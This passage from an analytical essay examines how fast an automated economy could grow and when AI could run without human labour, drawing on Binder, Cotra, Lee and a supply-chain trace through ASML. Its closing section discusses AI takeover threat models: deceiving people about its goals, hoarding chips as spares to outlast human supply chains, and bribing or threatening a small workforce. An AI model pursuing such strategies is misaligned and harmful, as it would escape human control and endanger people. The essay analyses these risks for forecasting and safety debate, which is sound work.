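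Oil would run short much sooner, because making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate, so a large automated economy would have to switch to other energy sources early.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to support 30 times today's GDP. Binder's figures for oil and copper broadly support this. But thirtyfold growth is nearly five doublings, so the objection doesn't rule out the first two or three.

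### The first few years

These growth rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is 1.1% of American output today, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Binder modelled this shift using 71 broad industries. Machinery output could double within months, because it starts so small. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again, since the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might hire more people for a while.

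A simplified version of this model shows why the first doubling takes so long. Suppose that investors put a share s of today's GDP into automated industry every year, and that this industry reinvests all its own output and grows at a rate g. If $2 of equipment produces $1 of output a year, automated industry matches today's GDP after

```
t = ln(1 + 2g/s) / g   years
```

With g = 0.5 and s = 10%, this takes 4.8 years. If investors put in 1% of GDP, it takes 9.2 years. Cutting the investment by 90% only about doubles the time because most of the equipment comes from reinvestment.

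The supply of robot parts points to a similar pace. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 would be plausible if demand suddenly soared. Reaching even the lower figure from about 13,000 in 2025 would require output to double every seven months. Output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. Wartime production is perhaps a closer comparison. According to a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, output of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year, but the aircraft makers already had working designs.

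Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* includes a much slower estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid that can fully replace a person to 100 million or a billion of them. The estimates differ partly because Binder's model starts with a robot that is ready for mass production, while a first prototype may still be expensive and hard to repair.

Recent experience with electricity also suggests a slower start. A company can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but large transformers take two to four years to arrive and high-voltage lines often take seven to ten years or more, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Much of the wait for transformers is a backlog of orders that new factories would shorten, but robots would not speed up the permits and lawsuits that account for much of the wait for power lines.

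### Chip-making equipment

Input-output tables combine many products into one industry, so they can miss a shortage of one particular machine. A Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for a chip plant raises a likely example in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. ASML makes about 65 a year. (The post also gives this as a quarterly figure, but the yearly one fits its argument.)

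Better planning would not remove the need for trial production, because a change in one step may cause faults hundreds of steps later, and each trial can take months. Plants making the newest chips have typically needed one or two years of trial and error before enough of their chips worked. The engineer expects that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and directed capable humanoid robots, production of advanced chips would grow by only 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, up from 14%. The engineer calls this estimate a guess.

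The input-output method can allow for slow assembly, since a company can start building more machines earlier. But it can't show whether ASML's suppliers of mirrors and lasers could double their output every year, because it assumes that every industry can expand at a constant cost.

How much a chip shortage matters depends on how much computing an automated worker needs. If chip production grew by 18% a year while everything else doubled, each chip would have to do about 1.7 times as much work every year to keep up. AI has been improving faster than that, judging by how quickly its price has fallen. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, which is a cautious assumption for most industries, but for chips it leaves out the efficiency gains that would make a shortage manageable.

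The starting figure is uncertain too. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. The tenfold cost increase in the table covers only part of that range. Binder accepts that chips and robots could limit growth more than energy does, and that their limits are harder to work out from basic physics.

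### Tasks that resist automation

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every task in production, although they still can't do some repairs and wiring. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter less than people expect. If people had to keep doing one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone who had been doing the other nineteen could move to the remaining one.

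The arithmetic is right if workers are interchangeable. But at one doubling a year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years, and the number of people doing the remaining task would also have to double every year. The Samsung engineer says a new technician in a chip plant needs eight to ten weeks of training for the simplest jobs and two years to qualify fully. Colleges might train people fast enough for a while. Once output had grown twentyfold, human labour would limit growth again, as in the weak-link models, unless AI could do the last tasks by then, as Binder expects it could.

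### Demand and regulation

Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. So even though people can eat only so much food, there could be enough demand for the economy to double every year for at least three years, and countries competing for military power might want more. But investors will build factories only if they expect somebody to pay for the output, and people who have lost their jobs may be unable to buy it. The calculation doesn't address this, because it covers only how fast the machines allow the economy to grow, regardless of who owns the output.

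The calculation also leaves out regulation, except where it causes delay. If all the equipment in the two-industry example took seven years to come into use, as a power line might, the growth rate would fall from 0.57 to about 0.15. The economy would then double every four or five years, still far faster than any large economy grows today. The calculation does not cover a ban on robots, but Binder argues that somebody would always allow them, because a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't. This is a reasonable political argument, but input-output tables provide no evidence for it, and governments have sometimes kept profitable technologies under tight control.

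The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year makes it hard to argue that factories can't multiply quickly, but it doesn't show that people will let them.

### Whether AGI could run the robots

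The calculation assumes that AI can operate machines about as well as people can. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have this ability, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and quick control. He adds that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that they later built underwater structures and performed surgery in similar ways.

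Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that one. But it would only be guaranteed to match a human operator working through cameras, who is usually slower and clumsier than someone on the spot. Judging by its results on the RoboDojo tests, current AI is well short of even that level, though the models are improving quickly.

Binder's result could hold even if robots are slow. A robot that works at a tenth of a person's speed is roughly like one that costs ten times as much, and the economy still doubles in 18 months when both robots and computing cost ten times as much. A robot that can't do the job at any speed is a much bigger problem, because making it cheaper doesn't help.

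## Whether AI could manage without human labour

An economy can grow quickly while people still do a few essential jobs, but it can't continue without them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone at which no such jobs remain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, she considers a population of AI systems together with their chips, robots, factories and power stations. She calls this whole system self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died.

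To keep the AIs running, robots would first need to operate the power stations, repair power lines and buildings, and replace chips as they failed. To grow, the AIs could first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Then they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build more data centres. Cotra adds that they would eventually have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

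The milestone depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could repair power lines but people had built only a hundred suitable robots, the grid might fail before the AI could make more. Cotra doesn't expect such a gap to last long, because AI companies and chipmakers are keen to automate, they face less regulation than businesses that deal with the public, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that lag behind. She thinks these companies would adopt capable AI widely within a couple of years. She also thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

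In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how much an industry's output would fall if everyone stopped working. In every major industry today, output would fall by 100%, since even a modern farm's tractors and harvesters would soon stand idle. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can't improve on a good program's moves.

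An automated industry could be adequate at making chips and electricity without being quite self-sufficient. Data-centre chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. If they last six years, the AI population needs to replace about a sixth of its chips every year to stay the same size. An industry that made half that number would be adequate, but the population would gradually shrink to half its size.

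If AI reached supremacy in AI production, Cotra thinks people would be "worse than useless" at any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or putting something into space. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need, and would then mainly need enough robots. The step from research to physical skills is the least certain, because AI research is remote work and success at it may not carry over to repairing machines.

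### Cotra and Lee on when it could happen

Cotra debated her forecast in Asterisk in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who doubts that an AI could recruit enough helpers. She said it would "more likely than not" happen within 10 years, and could well happen sooner. Lee said that "20 years is the earliest it sounds plausible to me" and put the chance of it happening by then at "less than 10%". His median was 50 years, and he gave a "10 or 20%" chance that it never happens.

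Lee's estimate comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he had watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at walking pace. They seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon, and Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits have held them back. Self-driving cars had a harder technical problem. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means failing a hundredth as often. Waymo now has cars that work, but it will need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

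The comparison with self-driving cars may be too pessimistic for some of the work, because a robot in a fenced-off mine can drop a rock and try again, without having to be safe among pedestrians from its first day as a car does. But safety can't fully explain why the cars have spread slowly, since Starship's robots were slow-moving and fairly harmless and also spread slowly.

Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their control software, and that better AI could get much more out of existing bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless to most businesses, however good its software. The recent gains by Figure and Google DeepMind came largely from better models, which supports Cotra's view, but success rates at folding towels are weak evidence of how often the robots break.

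They also disagree about whether companies will have a reason to automate everything. Clara Collier, who moderated, suggested that a chip plant able to run by itself would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save some wages but the machines might not run much faster. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from opening more plants, since chipmakers can't keep up with the demand for AI chips. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but questioned whether routine physical work was the obstacle, because chip plants have already automated most of it.

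Lee thinks companies will usually automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire somebody for the rest. This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, because self-sufficiency requires automating the remainder too, including jobs too rare to be worth automating. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training. If that works, nobody has to make a business case for automating each job separately.

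Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because it would lack what thousands of specialists knew, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, since doing so is profitable. She adds that future AIs may learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

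Humanoid robots might not be needed. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch. Cotra is reluctant to give this route a very low probability. The possibility makes her forecast hard to test, because progress on such machines might not show up in any statistics about robots.

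Cotra and Lee both described what would change their minds about the robot route within two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made and how well robots cope with changes in their surroundings. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or a lack of demand. She would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics made no progress at all. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would count a rapid rise in numbers as evidence against his view even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

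Cotra and Lee interpret specialized machines differently. Cotra counts any automation of mines, power stations and chip plants as progress. Lee regards humanoids as the test, because a company that buys other robots probably still needs people to load and repair them.

Progress has clearly continued on Cotra's measure of general-purpose control. There are still few humanoids, but Denain and Rivière estimate that existing suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, could support production of about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

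### Tracing a chip back to its suppliers

Cotra said she would most like to see a map of everything AI needs, showing which steps people do and which machines do. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Following a single part helps show why her estimate is so large.

If an AI chip in a data centre fails, its replacement will almost certainly come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and TSMC joins this memory to the rest of the chip. Chip plants still need technicians to maintain their machines.

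One of those machines is an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. It contains over 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and 2 km of hosing, according to ASML (2023). It makes its light by hitting tiny droplets of tin with a laser up to 60,000 times a second. ASML's staff assemble the machines and help install them.

When an ASML machine breaks down, first-line engineers work on it at the plant. The company's *Our business strategy* describes the job of Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer in Arizona, who studies the machine's data remotely and coordinates the repair. An AI that could do any remote job could do much of Alameda's work, but it would still need somebody at the machine. ASML already uses AI to predict and diagnose faults, though it says its newest machines "still rely heavily on human expertise".

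The repair may need a new part. ASML's *Customer support* says the company keeps spares near its customers, meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours and has about 10,000 support staff. If everyone disappeared, those spares would last for a while, but then the AI would have to make the parts. About 80% of what goes into ASML's machines, by cost, comes from other companies. The mirrors, which the German company Zeiss helped develop, have more than 100 layers. Silicon Canals reports that many suppliers work with ASML's engineers for years to develop a part, so a finished drawing may not include everything another factory would need to make it.

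Even a simple metal bracket for the machine needs a CNC mill and a machinist to set it up. Saville (2026), who has a commercial interest in CNC software, traces data-centre equipment back to machine shops and warns that these shops are running out of operators. The mill also wears out, and its maker depends on precision bearings, position sensors and, for the best machines, hand scraping. The mill's controller contains chips, although not the most advanced kind, so the supply chain leads back to a chip plant.

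| Step | What machines mostly do | Where people are indispensable today |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Run the AI and monitor the equipment | Repairing power and cooling, replacing failed hardware |
| Chip plant | Process wafers and carry them between machines | Opening, repairing and recalibrating the machines |
| Lithography machine | Print circuits and report faults | Assembly, installation and difficult repairs |
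| Machine shop | Cut the metal | Working out how to hold new parts, setting up and checking |
| Maker of the mill | Cut and grind most parts | Final assembly, and scraping for the most precise machines |

A full map would have many more branches, including mines, the power grid and builders. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* notes that the US government's 2025 AI plan treats skilled labour as a constraint on building AI infrastructure, along with chips, money and electricity.

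ASML's older machines are a small, real version of Lee's thought experiment. The PAS 5500 dates from the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. ASML's *Strategic report* says that obsolete electronics and the retirement of experienced engineers have made them harder to support. For about ten years the company has been recovering documents, working out how old components function and redesigning some of them, and it aims to keep the machines going until at least 2035. So people can recover lost knowledge without the original experts, which supports Cotra's view. But ASML had working machines, existing suppliers and plenty of engineers who understood newer models.

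The number of suppliers also matters. ASML has 5,100. Suppose each had an independent 99.9% chance of being able to run without people. The chance that all of them could would be

```
0.999^5100 = 0.006
```

or 0.6%, and on average about five would fail. The real odds may be better, since some of these companies probably supply nothing essential, and a robot that could do one supplier's work could often do another's. An AI with enough spare parts might also have time to fix five problems. But it would have to fix them after the people who understood them had gone, and ASML is only one of a chip plant's suppliers.

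### What dependence on people means for safety

Some people find this dependence reassuring. AI Impacts argues that a powerful AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself, because the grid would fail and nobody would make new chips. An AI with long-term goals would therefore want to keep people working. Although it might believe it could run the supply chain alone, it could be sure only by trying, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. Forcing or persuading the right workers to help would also be hard, because they are spread across many countries.

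This is a good argument against one scenario, in which an AI kills everyone without warning while people still run everything. A reader of the post objected that it misses partial solutions because it doesn't try to solve the problem from the AI's side. For example, the AI could switch off most of the world's chips and keep them as spares, then run the rest on solar panels and batteries. If it had capable robots, that might give it much longer than five to seven years to restart production.

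The point about detection is weaker if Cotra is right about profits. An AI would not need to practise chip manufacture secretly if its owners were paying for it to learn. Automated mines and chip plants would be easy to see, but they would look like ordinary business investments.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also treats AI's dependence on people as an obstacle. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a RAND study of how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to cause human extinction. According to the study, AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its plans, and the ability to carry on without human support. The study covered only extinction, however. Vermeer expects that a nuclear war started by AI would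 leave survivors, but he still calls it cataclysmic.

An AI can do great harm long before it can maintain its own power supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that software already affects finance, transport and industry through the systems it is connected to and the people who act on its output. The prospect of its own destruction might not deter an AI that miscalculated or had no long-term goals.

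Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that a loss of control would probably be permanent, so an AI would not need to replace its workers quickly. Lee himself thinks AI could in principle run a society in which people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions, and that this could happen a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people would refuse.

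Even if AI needed human workers, that wouldn't protect everyone. If it needed 50 million people, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The number would be higher if those workers also needed farmers, doctors and teachers, but most people could still be unneeded.

Dependence on human labour gives people some power, because they can stop working. *Liberty by Design* makes this point about human leaders. Companies, governments and armies fail if enough people walk out, and most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, but a fully automated army would have no soldiers who could refuse. The ability to refuse would also check an AI that needed millions of workers in many countries, provided they realized what was happening and could act together.

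*The Silicon Leash* argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on a working human economy for its chips, and that neither side could safely turn on the other. That may describe the present supply chain fairly well, but the essay's claim that nobody can design a way around this dependence is too strong. Each robot that takes over a repair makes the AI slightly less dependent on people. Lee thinks tens of millions of people would still be needed even if AI made all the decisions, because every remote mine and telephone pole needs somebody nearby. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands. Companies might automate everyone else's work simply to make more chips, and an AI would then need to bribe, threaten or persuade only a small group.
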